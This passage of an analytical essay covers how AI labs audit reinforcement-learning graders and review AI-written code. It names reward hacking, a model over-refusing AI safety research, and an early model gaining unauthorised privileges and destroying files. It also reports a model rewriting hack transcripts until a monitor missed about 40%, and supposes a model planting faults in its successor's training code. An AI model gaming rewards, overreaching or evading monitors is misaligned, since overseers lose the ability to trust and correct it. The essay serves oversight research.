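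The reviewer would also have to know that reasoning in the input is a fault, because it looks like ordinary text describing the attempt. Redwood Research stresses that someone would have had to tell the auditor what to look for, and notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had its reasoning exposed apparently because Anthropic's priorities on the matter were unclear. A careful reviewer given unclear priorities could have read all 100 inputs and approved them.

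A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A random audit of 100 samples would have had at most about a 1% chance of including an affected one. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some audits on especially influential parts of training. If 0.01% of all episodes were affected and all of them fell in the last hundredth of the run, a reviewer sampling only there would need about 300 episodes, instead of nearly 30,000, for a 95% chance of finding one.

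Software could do better than people at checking whether a model's reasoning affects its score. Redwood Research proposes taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning, and running the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning affects it. A person has to think of the test, but software can then run it on every environment.

Redwood Research estimates that it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the fault in the 4.6 models and a couple of person-weeks to build a fairly reliable process for catching it before training. Redwood admits that it is speculating wildly about Anthropic's internal workings, but guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that every environment kept the reasoning out. It also acknowledges that checks are harder before the first production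 run, when engineers may not yet have a representative sample of environments. That difficulty does not excuse missing the fault again in Mythos Preview, after it had affected two models.

### Checks before and during training

Anthropic checks environments before training on them, looking for ways to hack the reward and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its scoring. These checks found numerous problems, which engineers fixed, but they did not catch every faulty environment in time. Anthropic has not measured how effective the checks are, so the large number of repairs could mean that the checks work well or that there were many faults to begin with.

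In a separate check, Anthropic scored environments for whether they might encourage a model to seek power. People reviewed the highest-scoring ones and found nothing concerning. This is escalation review, so the result is reliable only if the scoring put any dangerous environments near the top.

Monitoring during training provides a second chance to catch faults. Anthropic tested a key component of its monitoring on realistic reward hacks, and about 90% of them triggered it often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue had they appeared in training. The component did not reliably catch attempts in which the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. Both look much like ordinary work. The component also passed one hack because the instructions had described that behaviour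 as permissible. Anthropic uses such instructions to stop a model from generalising from a hack to worse behaviour.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated all the tested hacks as severe. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 edits, about 40% fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. Google's accident shows how a developer could unintentionally create some of that training pressure.

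Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview during internal use in complex settings, after its standard tests had missed it. Monitoring had shown loosely similar reward hacking during training, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real work. Anthropic then added environments that penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised privileges or destroying files to get around an obstacle. These environments did not reward finishing the task, because that could have taught the model to do the same things more discreetly.

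Anthropic thinks this behaviour came mainly from accidental generalisation, though errors in the environments may have contributed. Other research also suggests that reward hacks can have wider effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated ones. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits learned in training can carry over to new tasks and that other models can learn them. However, Anthropic has not found that small changes to its production training readily produce a model with coherent or subtle misalignment. A faulty grader may therefore do damage beyond its own task, but will not necessarily do so.

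### What "verified" means for an environment

Reading every grader was more realistic when people built each environment by hand. Microsoft's report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model describes 265,617 verified software environments drawn from 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), or about one environment for every 384 pull requests. How much a reviewer can learn from this low yield depends on what the filters test for.

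A pull request that fixes a bug often includes tests for the fix, so it can supply both a task and a way to grade it. To check the task, software usually rebuilds the project as it was before the change and runs the tests, at least some of which should fail. It then applies the original programmer's change and runs the tests again, and they should all pass. These results confirm that the project runs, the task is not already done, and at least one solution earns the reward.

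The first version of the three-line grader would fail this check, because the unfixed program already scores 1. The repaired version would pass, because the unfixed program produces "1 failed, 11 passed" and scores 0, and the correct fix produces "12 passed" and scores 1. The environment would then count as verified even though the model could still score 1 by deleting a test.

Automatic verification of this kind tries only two solutions, doing nothing and the known correct answer, while the model tries many others during training. Some wrong solutions will pass the tests, and some correct ones will fail because the tests require a function name not given in the instructions. The check also does not show whether the model can find the original fix in the project's files, or whether the reward code receives the model's reasoning.

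Engineers can add automatic tests for many of these faults. They can run deliberately wrong solutions, or have an AI agent try to earn the reward without doing the task. These tests help protect the environment against the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of. An agent trying to cheat may discover others, but it may miss them too if it comes from the same model family as the AI that built the environment.

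### Whether review time is best spent here

Human review is more feasible for graders than for synthetic prose. If a person needed an hour to understand each of Microsoft's 265,617 environments, a hundred people working 1,800 hours a year would need about a year and a half, or 148 person-years in total. That would be expensive and slow, but the same hundred people would need about 2,300 years to read the synthetic text generated for Trinity Large. At ten minutes per environment, they could finish the environments in about three months, though ten minutes may not be enough to work out who can write to a log.

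Faults in code are also easier to trace than faults in prose. Once a reviewer finds a grader that reads only the last line of a log, software can search for all the others that do the same. A random sample of 299 environments will probably include at least one with any fault that affects 1% of them, and a search could then find many of the remaining 2,600 or so with that fault. There is no comparable search for a subtly bad attitude in synthetic dialogues.

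Giving every environment the same attention would still be a poor use of reviewers' time. Many graders call shared code that runs tests or passes the results on, and an error there can affect thousands of environments. People should read that code in full. Even better, engineers can write the shared code so that it removes the model's reasoning from the input before any grader receives it. Reviewers would then need to check only one piece of code, instead of one per environment, to confirm that graders don't see the reasoning. For the rest, reviewers could prioritize environments that supply a large share of episodes or are used late in training.

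The argument is weaker when the grader is a model. A reviewer can read its instructions, which may fit on a page, and still not know that it gives full marks to confident wrong answers. People have to test such a grader on examples, as they do with the judges of synthetic text.

Reading code before training also depends on a person anticipating what the model will try, and the model gets far more attempts than the person does. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time reading the highest-scoring attempts, particularly after a sudden rise in the average score. If half the successes are cheats, five randomly chosen successes have a 97% chance of including at least one. Reviewers who find a fault this way find it after the model has begun to learn it, but engineers can still stop the run, repair the grader and go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

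Some training faults, like the one Yandex found in its long documents, are not in any single item. Anthropic found that one of its models was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the problem to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features.

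## Merged code at Anthropic and OpenAI

A grader written by an AI affects training only after somebody merges it into the codebase the company runs. Software companies have traditionally had a colleague read each pull request before merging it, so this is the obvious place for people to review training code. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how this step works now that AI writes most of the changes. Their figures cover company software in general, and the share of AI-written code in training systems could differ.

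### How much of the code Claude writes

In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. Before then, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on automating its own work. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its system for crediting lines to Claude has gaps, and because some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people.

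Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* uses a looser measure and reports that 70–90% of code is "written with Claude Code assistance". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that if Anthropic thinks the share is important, it should publish it somewhere more credible, such as a system card, and specify what it counts. Whether AI wrote the code or only assisted matters for review, because an engineer who types a function has read it at least once.

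Some staff at the two companies no longer write code by hand. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, each written entirely by Claude. Fortune (2026) reported this and quoted an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon, who had also stopped writing code. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that by June he had not written a line by hand for about eight months. An eight-hour day without meetings would allow less than 18 minutes for each of 27 pull requests, including the time to decide what the change should do, which may be plenty for correcting a typo but is very little for a new grader.

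An anonymous Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's account, but someone in that position could approve a change without understanding it well enough to review it meaningfully.

### Eight times as much to read

The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

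Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects that even this is somewhat too high. The number of lines is a better measure of a reviewer's workload. If Claude takes 80 lines to do what a person would have done in 40, someone has to read the extra 40 even though the company gains nothing from them.

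Suppose that in 2024 reading every change once took a tenth of an engineer's time. At the same reading speed, eight times the volume takes

$$0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$$

or four fifths of it. The engineer would have one day a week left for everything else, including telling the agents what to do. If reading had taken an eighth of the time in 2024, it would now take all of it. The starting figure of a tenth is only an assumption, but it doesn't have to be very large before full reading becomes impossible.

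Hiring more engineers would not solve this, because the eightfold figure is per engineer, and each new engineer who works like the others adds as much code as they can read. A company could hire people who only review code, but it would need a great many of them.

When engineers typed their own code, someone understood each change before the reviewer opened it. If the engineer now describes the goal and Claude works out the method, the reviewer may be the first person to look at how the code works. Engineers could use the time they save on typing to read code. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck.

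### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic has responded mainly by having Claude review more of the code. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced a commercial version of the automated reviewer that Anthropic already ran on nearly every pull request of its own. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and Anthropic said that both its staff and its customers were short of time for review, with many pull requests skimmed rather than read closely.

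When an engineer or an agent opens a pull request, the system sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel. Agents then try to verify each suspected bug, to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The author receives one summary comment and comments on specific lines. Large or complicated changes get more agents. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25.

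After Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer's own comments could account for the whole increase, so it isn't evidence that people were reading more closely. The figures also measure comments, not faults caught. The 46% of pull requests without substantive comments may have had nothing wrong with them, or may have had faults that neither Claude nor a person noticed.

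The reviewer reported problems in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 problems per pull request, and in 31% of those with under 50 changed lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, although busy engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The figure doesn't measure missed bugs, because engineers can only mark comments the reviewer made.

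Automated review can find bugs that a person might miss. An engineer changed a single line in a service at Anthropic, in what looked like a routine change that colleagues would approve quickly. The automated reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have stopped the service from authenticating users. The engineer said they would not have caught the problem. In another case, the reviewer was reading changes to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found an older bug in neighbouring code that erased stored encryption keys on every sync. A person reading only the changed lines would have had no reason to look there. Reviewers also need to look beyond the changed lines when they check graders such as the three-line example in the previous section.

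At launch, the system could not approve a pull request, which Anthropic described as "still a human call". Engineers will catch some faults that Claude missed if they read the whole change and use the system's comments as a second opinion, but none if they do escalation review and look only at the flagged lines.

### The test on past incidents

Anthropic also checked whether the automated reviewer would have found the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use its models. According to *When AI builds itself*, reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached the public.

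These bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers and tests, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. Anthropic notes that the engineers who wrote the code are among the best in the world at building such systems. The result is good evidence for adding an automated reviewer to existing checks.

The test on past incidents is much weaker evidence for replacing human reviewers, because it included only faults that the existing process had missed. Faults that people caught before merging never caused incidents, so the test left them out. Claude might catch nearly all of those faults or only half, and a company that wants to stop human reading needs to know that share, which a test on past incidents can't measure.

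The test also used known bugs. In a real review, engineers would have had to pick out the useful warnings from comments on harmless changes, and they might have dismissed some of those warnings.

Training code raises a further problem, because its bugs may never cause an incident. When a website breaks, users complain within minutes, and engineers trace the failure to a particular change. But when a data-processing bug attaches some scores to the wrong answers, the training run finishes normally and produces a model that is slightly worse or has an odd habit. A similar test of training code could include only the faults that Anthropic had eventually noticed, such as the error that exposed written reasoning to reward code. The reviewer might do well on those and still do badly on faults that are harder to notice.

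To catch that error, an automated reviewer, like a human auditor, would also need access to the rule that graders must not see the reasoning. Recognizing a bug that breaks a website rarely requires knowing such a company rule.

Training code can also fail in obvious ways, such as crashing, and Claude has helped diagnose these failures. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

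### Which changes people still read

By July 2026, the team that builds Claude Code had stopped reading some changes altogether. In an on-stage interview, the programmer Simon Willison asked two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, whether a person reviews every line of production code. He published an edited transcript as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026).

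Whether a person reviews a change to Claude Code depends on the part of the product it affects. Important areas have a code owner, a named person who must approve any pull request that touches them. One such area is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Wu said that code owners manually review all of the most critical changes to the core. For complex changes, the author sometimes prepares a separate explanation to help reviewers. The automated reviewer checks every change and often does most of the reviewing. For a growing number of changes to the "outer layers", it is the only reviewer.

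The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. When the automated reviewer seemed to be catching all the issues in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, engineers look at the pull request that caused it, work out how the automated reviewer should have caught the problem, and add the pull request to a set of test cases. They run these tests on each new model to check that an upgrade doesn't bring back an old weakness.

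This is a better basis for removing people than the test on past incidents, because it compares the automated reviewer with people who were reading the same code. But even a perfect record would leave some uncertainty. If people and the automated reviewer found 50 faults between them in a set of files, and the automated reviewer caught all 50, it could still be missing almost 6% of such faults, by the same reasoning as in the sampling formula. The comparison would also leave out any faults that both missed.

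Once people stop reading code changes, the team learns about missed errors mainly from incidents. That is tolerable for a product whose users notice when a button fails. For software that can fail silently, the team would do better to keep reading a small random sample of the changes that no longer need human approval. This would take little time and would show whether more errors were getting through as the models and the code changed.

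People have also become less involved at the start of the process. Wu said that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. A team can ask it once to watch a channel for bug reports, and it will propose fixes for as long as the channel exists, without anyone requesting each one. If a fix is in the outer layers, it could go from bug report to merged code without anyone considering it.

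Wu said the team is generally trying to reach a point "where humans don't need to be in the loop". Until then, the distinction between core and outer layers seems sensible, and graders and shared training code would clearly belong in the core. But Wu and Shihipar were talking about products, so their account doesn't show who reads Anthropic's training code.

### Thirty thousand merges a day

Anthropic's output then grew much faster. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes per day in May 2026 and over 30,000 per day by September. Its source control system, the software that stores the codebase and records every change to it, was based on the widely used program Git and could not keep up, so a team of seven built a replacement called Scion.

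The change also affected review. Willison's blog post with the same title, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), reproduces Anthropic's chart of daily merges. They were all ordinary pull requests until late May, but by mid-July change requests in Antique, a new in-house review system, had almost completely replaced them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reinvents Source Control As Claude Floods the World With Code* (2026) mentions that Anthropic built AI-assisted review tools alongside Scion. The 16% and 54% figures therefore describe a system that Anthropic has since largely stopped using.

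A twelvefold increase in four months is hard to reconcile with people closely reading every change. If the total time people spent reading stayed the same, a change that got ten minutes in May would get 50 seconds in September. To give every change ten minutes, Anthropic would need 5,000 hours of reading per day, or 625 people reading for eight hours each. Some of the new changes may be quick to read because they are tiny, but they would have to be very tiny for people to read them all closely.

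Anthropic's descriptions of its bottleneck have changed too. *When AI builds itself* described human code review as a new bottleneck. By October, Anthropic was naming source control, builds and automatic testing, all systems "built for human scale". If people had still been reading everything, a twelvefold rise in code would have made human review a worse bottleneck. The most likely explanation is that automated review took over much of the work, as it had in the outer layers of Claude Code.

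People still influenced the design of Scion. Anthropic makes heavy use of adversarial review, in which a model looks for flaws in model-written work. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company calls this "incredibly effective in many ways" but also "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from overcomplicating parts of the system to handle hypothetical problems. Automated review can therefore lead to more code. An engineer who knows the system's purpose can recognize an unnecessary safeguard without reading every line.

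### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

From the start, one team at OpenAI did not require people to read the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's experiment, which began in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would not write any code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it, including tests, documentation, internal tools and evaluation software. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

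Even reading all the code once would have taken most of the team's time. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading a million lines takes 2,000 hours. Three people who each work 1,800 hours a year work a total of 2,250 hours in five months.

Engineers described a task and let Codex work, sometimes for more than six hours and often overnight. Codex then reviewed its own changes, requested specific kinds of review from other agents, answered their comments and revised the code until all the agent reviewers approved the changes. People could review a pull request but did not have to, and agents often merged their own. The team kept few checks that could block a merge, reasoning that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. Lopopolo adds that having so few checks would be irresponsible in a project with few changes.

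Automatic checks took the place of reading the code. The engineers divided each part of the product into layers and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, programs that scan code for violations of set rules, enforced this structure along with naming conventions and limits on file size. Their error messages included instructions for fixing the problem, which Codex then followed. The team also gave Codex access to the running product, with its logs and performance measurements, so it could reproduce a bug, fix it and record a video of the result.

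The team previously spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop", and still did not keep up. It replaced this with written principles and background agents that look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. When an engineer comments in review, the team tries to turn the comment into documentation or an automatic rule, so that the same judgement applies to all later code.

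Linters and tests are a serious alternative to reading the code. A rule that runs on every change catches every violation it covers, which a tired reviewer can't do. Such rules work for properties that can be defined in advance, such as which layer may call which. They are much less useful for deciding whether a grader rewards the right behaviour. Codex also wrote the linters and tests, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the checks.

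Lopopolo warns against assuming that the approach works elsewhere without similar investment, and says the team doesn't yet know how coherent such a codebase will remain over the years. A commentary also called *Harness Engineering*, published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that good automatic checks should direct human input to where it matters most and need not aim to eliminate it. The OpenAI team focused its input on priorities, acceptance criteria and the checks themselves, which was probably reasonable for a product with friendly internal users.

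Training software tolerates fewer errors, and agents are less reliable at some of it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Reinforcement learning depends on inference code because the model has to run to attempt its tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its researchers now contribute code faster, while people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. These decisions concern what the code produces, so a person could make them all well and still rely on a result that a bug had distorted.

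### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

Both companies use a model to review code that the same model, or a close relative, has written, so the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. If Claude wrongly believes that a library function returns its results in sorted order, it will write code that relies on this, and another copy of Claude may judge the code correct. Starting a fresh session helps with slips such as a forgotten line, which the second copy is unlikely to repeat, but not with a mistaken belief that both copies learned in training.

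The problem gets worse if the author checks its own work first. Suppose Claude makes 100 mistakes in a batch of code, recognises 80 of them on rereading, and fixes those before opening the pull request. A reviewer that recognises exactly the same mistakes will catch none of the remaining 20, even though it would have caught 80% of the mistakes in the original batch. A person who recognises only 30% of mistakes, independently of which ones Claude recognises, would catch about six. In reality the overlap is partial, and a reviewer that uses several agents for 20 minutes will find things the author missed. But a weaker reviewer with different weaknesses can still be more useful than you would expect from its average score.

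The usual reply is that people also skim and miss faults, as shown by the engineer who would have broken authentication with a one-line change and the claude.ai bugs that passed human review. If the person in the example above skims and recognises only 5% of mistakes, they will catch one of the 20. Most companies are choosing between automated review and a hurried reader rather than an attentive expert, and the automated reviewer may well be better at finding ordinary bugs.

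This reply only partly answers the objection. Giving the reviewer more time can fix skimming for a small amount of important code, but it would do less to correct a model's mistaken belief. Also, if a model ever deliberately planted a fault in its successor's training code, a copy of that model might recognise the fault and let it through, while a person who didn't share its aim might object.

Using another company's model as the reviewer might avoid some of the shared weaknesses while keeping the speed. Willison often has Claude and OpenAI's GPT check each other's work for flaws on his own projects. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes, but fewer than two copies of one model would.

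Anthropic's published results do little to settle how large the overlap is. The company measures the success of Claude Code sessions with a Claude judge, which could use the same criteria for success as the model that wrote the code. Anthropic describes the code behind the bugs in its test on past incidents as the work of its engineers, so that test mostly shows that Claude can find mistakes that people made and other people missed. Running the same test on bugs in code that Claude wrote, with reviewers from several model families and a few engineers who had enough time, would measure the blind spots directly.

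## Code review under rising volume: open-source projects, Meta and 655 firms

Anthropic and OpenAI have published little about how closely people read the changes they still review. Larger datasets exist for open-source AI projects, Meta, and several hundred companies that track their engineers' work. All of them show a sharp rise in the amount of code, but they give conflicting evidence on whether people now review it less carefully.

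### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues counted reviews and comments on pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, the website where most open-source developers host their code. They included every public project from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects from 45 larger organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The organisations merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter.

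The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, a rise of 183%. Among contributors with detectable AI use, the rise was 202%. Detection relies on traces such as the signature that Claude Code adds to its work. Many tools leave no traces, so the 17% of pull requests that had them in the last quarter is a minimum for AI use. The changes without detected AI use must include a good deal of AI-written code, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

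A merged change counts as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. These are the results for June 2026:

| Type of change | Merged | Reviewed, all changes pooled | Reviewed, projects weighted by core committers | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
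| Bulk accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

In the pooled column, a project that merges 1,000 changes counts ten times as much as one that merges 100. For the weighted column, Bodkin and colleagues calculated a separate rate for each project and gave more weight to projects with more core committers, the people who regularly add code. The gap between AI-assisted and other changes disappears in the weighted column.

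An invented example shows how this can happen. A large project with 20 core committers merges 900 ordinary changes and 100 AI-assisted ones, and reviews 80% of each kind. A small project with two core committers merges 100 of each and reviews 40%. Neither project reviews AI-assisted changes less often than ordinary ones, but half of the AI-assisted changes come from the small project, against a tenth of the ordinary ones. The pooled review rate is therefore 60% for AI-assisted changes and 76% for ordinary ones. If each project is weighted by its number of core committers, both rates are 76%. The real gap probably has a similar cause, with AI-assisted changes concentrated in projects where a few people merge a lot of code and review less of everything.

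The weighted rate suggests that reviewers don't approve AI-written code without checking it properly, and it is a better guide to that question than the pooled rate. The pooled rate better measures how much code is merged without review, since an unreviewed fault does the same harm whatever the size of the team. It is affected most by 42 bulk accounts, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation tools, though not necessarily with AI. In June 2026 these accounts produced 15% of merged changes and 39% of the unreviewed ones. With them included, the reviewed share of all merged changes fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68%.

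The share of the bulk accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20%. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter of the study, the June figure was still 44%. Much of the fall therefore comes from projects that were not in the data at the start.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

Comment rates fell much further than review rates. In early 2024, people left 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, changes without detected AI use received comments at 46% of that rate, and AI-assisted changes at 36%. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention.

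In the monthly tables, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 for changes without detected AI use and about 770 for changes with it. Over the same period, the number of comments per change fell by about a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Most of the drop in comments per line therefore comes from the changes getting longer.

Longer changes don't necessarily need more comments, because the line counts include generated files and copied third-party code, which reviewers have never read line by line. Automated reviewers and linters may also now make remarks that a colleague used to make, in which case fewer human comments would be no loss.

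The comment count also can't distinguish a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong from one who approves without reading, because neither leaves a comment. About three quarters of merged changes outside the bulk accounts had no inline human comment. The review rate is an even weaker measure of careful reading, since a single click counts as a review. If reviewers had gradually stopped reading the changes they approved, the review rate would have stayed steady while the comment rate fell, much as in the data. A similar pattern would appear if automated tools had taken over routine comments, so the GitHub figures justify concern about nominal oversight but don't establish it.

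### How Meta decides which changes can skip review

At Meta, the number of significant lines in each change made by a person rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases mean roughly three times as much code per developer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 80% of the increase in changes per developer to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell by an unpublished amount, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

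Meta's falling share of code changes reviewed within a day is good evidence that reviewers are overloaded, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read. A long queue lowers the share even when a team reads everything closely, and a team could reach 100% by approving every change unread.

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that selects which changes can be merged without a person reading them. It first checks the source of each AI-written change. Meta's agents follow runbooks, which are stored instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed them. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

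RADAR then assesses the change itself, starting with a machine-learning model that estimates how likely it is to cause an incident. Runbooks with a strong record can merge changes in the safest half, and most others only those in the safest fifth, though each part of the company can set its own thresholds. Finally, a language model reads the code and sorts every part into safe categories, such as formatting, or risky ones, such as a logic error. The model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, and any risky part sends the change to a person. Approved changes wait before merging so that someone can still object.

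The rules are stricter for code written by people. By default, only the safest 5% of changes qualify. The author can merge such a change immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, or skip human review if the change passes further checks.

Two other rules would be useful for training code. When automated edits follow fixed instructions without a language model, Meta reviews the instructions once instead of reviewing every edit. This saves effort in the same way as reading one piece of shared grading code instead of thousands of graders. Meta also blocks runbooks with names that include words such as "test", so that test infrastructure doesn't change without human oversight. Reward code often consists of tests, so an AI company that copied RADAR would have good reason to block automatic changes to reward code too.

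### What RADAR's error rates leave out

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted those changes a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. The underlying rates are not public, so nobody outside Meta can work out how many faults got through.

The comparison also flatters the automated review, because RADAR handles only changes that already looked safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% of changes then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate relative to the flagged changes is

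$$\frac{0.4/0.9}{0.6/0.1} \approx \frac{1}{13.5}$$

Sorting alone would therefore produce a thirteenfold difference even if nobody reviewed anything. Meta could measure what human review adds by randomly assigning half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. The closest evidence in the paper is a footnote about domain experts who examined the incidents. Its wording is awkward, but it seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is somewhat reassuring, although the experts had to guess in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed at the time.

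During the rollout, Meta relaxed one risk threshold from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they report the same two ratios for all 535,290 changes without separating those before and after the switch, so the average could hide a rise in faults among the newly admitted changes.

For training code, the bigger problem is that RADAR learns from incidents, and a faulty grader may never cause one. Its runbook's record would then stay clean, and the risk model would have no basis for rating similar changes as dangerous. An AI company would first have to pay auditors to find faults by reading code, then train the risk model on those faults.

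Human review also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers. Adams and colleagues think Meta loses little of this benefit now, because the changes that skip review differ from those people usually read. They warn that the loss may grow as RADAR covers more.

### Longer reviews at 655 companies

The evidence from ordinary companies is more encouraging about reviewers' attention. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) use records from Jellyfish, an analytics platform that companies use to track their engineers' work. They compare how companies' figures changed after adopting AI coding agents with changes over the same period at companies that adopted later or not at all. The difference is a fair estimate of the agents' effect if both groups would have followed similar trends without them.

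In the August version, with data up to March 2026, companies that adopted agents wrote 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more work. Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, the tasks that a team closes once the code is in use. Review took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026, covering 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. The newsletter writer Woodruff (2026), describing this version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7% after companies adopted agents. Resolved issues rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline. This increase is slightly above the limit in the August version, so a little more of the extra code may now be reaching users.

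The time from submitting a change to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Companies also moved people into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and that spent on review rose by 43.4%.

On these estimates, review labour grew almost exactly as fast as the number of lines, so labour per line stayed about the same. Comments per line rose by about 31%, whereas on GitHub they fell by more than half. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, even though each developer produced much more code.

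Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the paper. He now thinks review is working despite a heavy load, with people catching faults and sending code back.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a separate study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), also finds that the gains from AI shrink at the human steps between writing code and releasing it. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is hard to substitute for the other. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, companies would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%.

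### Slow review and careful review

The bottleneck in code review and the loss of human attention partly exclude each other, because reviewers who approve everything unread don't hold anything up. People often treat the two as one problem. A long queue suggests that someone is still reading the code, or at least that companies still require approval from a person who is busy. When a company's review queue disappears, the company may have hired more reviewers or built better tools, or its staff may have stopped reading.

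Even so, the company figures don't prove that people read more carefully. There were 35.7% more changes and each took 58.5% longer to review, so total work would have more than doubled if reviewers had spent all that time reading. Estimated labour rose by only 43.4%, so much of the extra time was probably spent waiting, for instance for the author to send a revised version.

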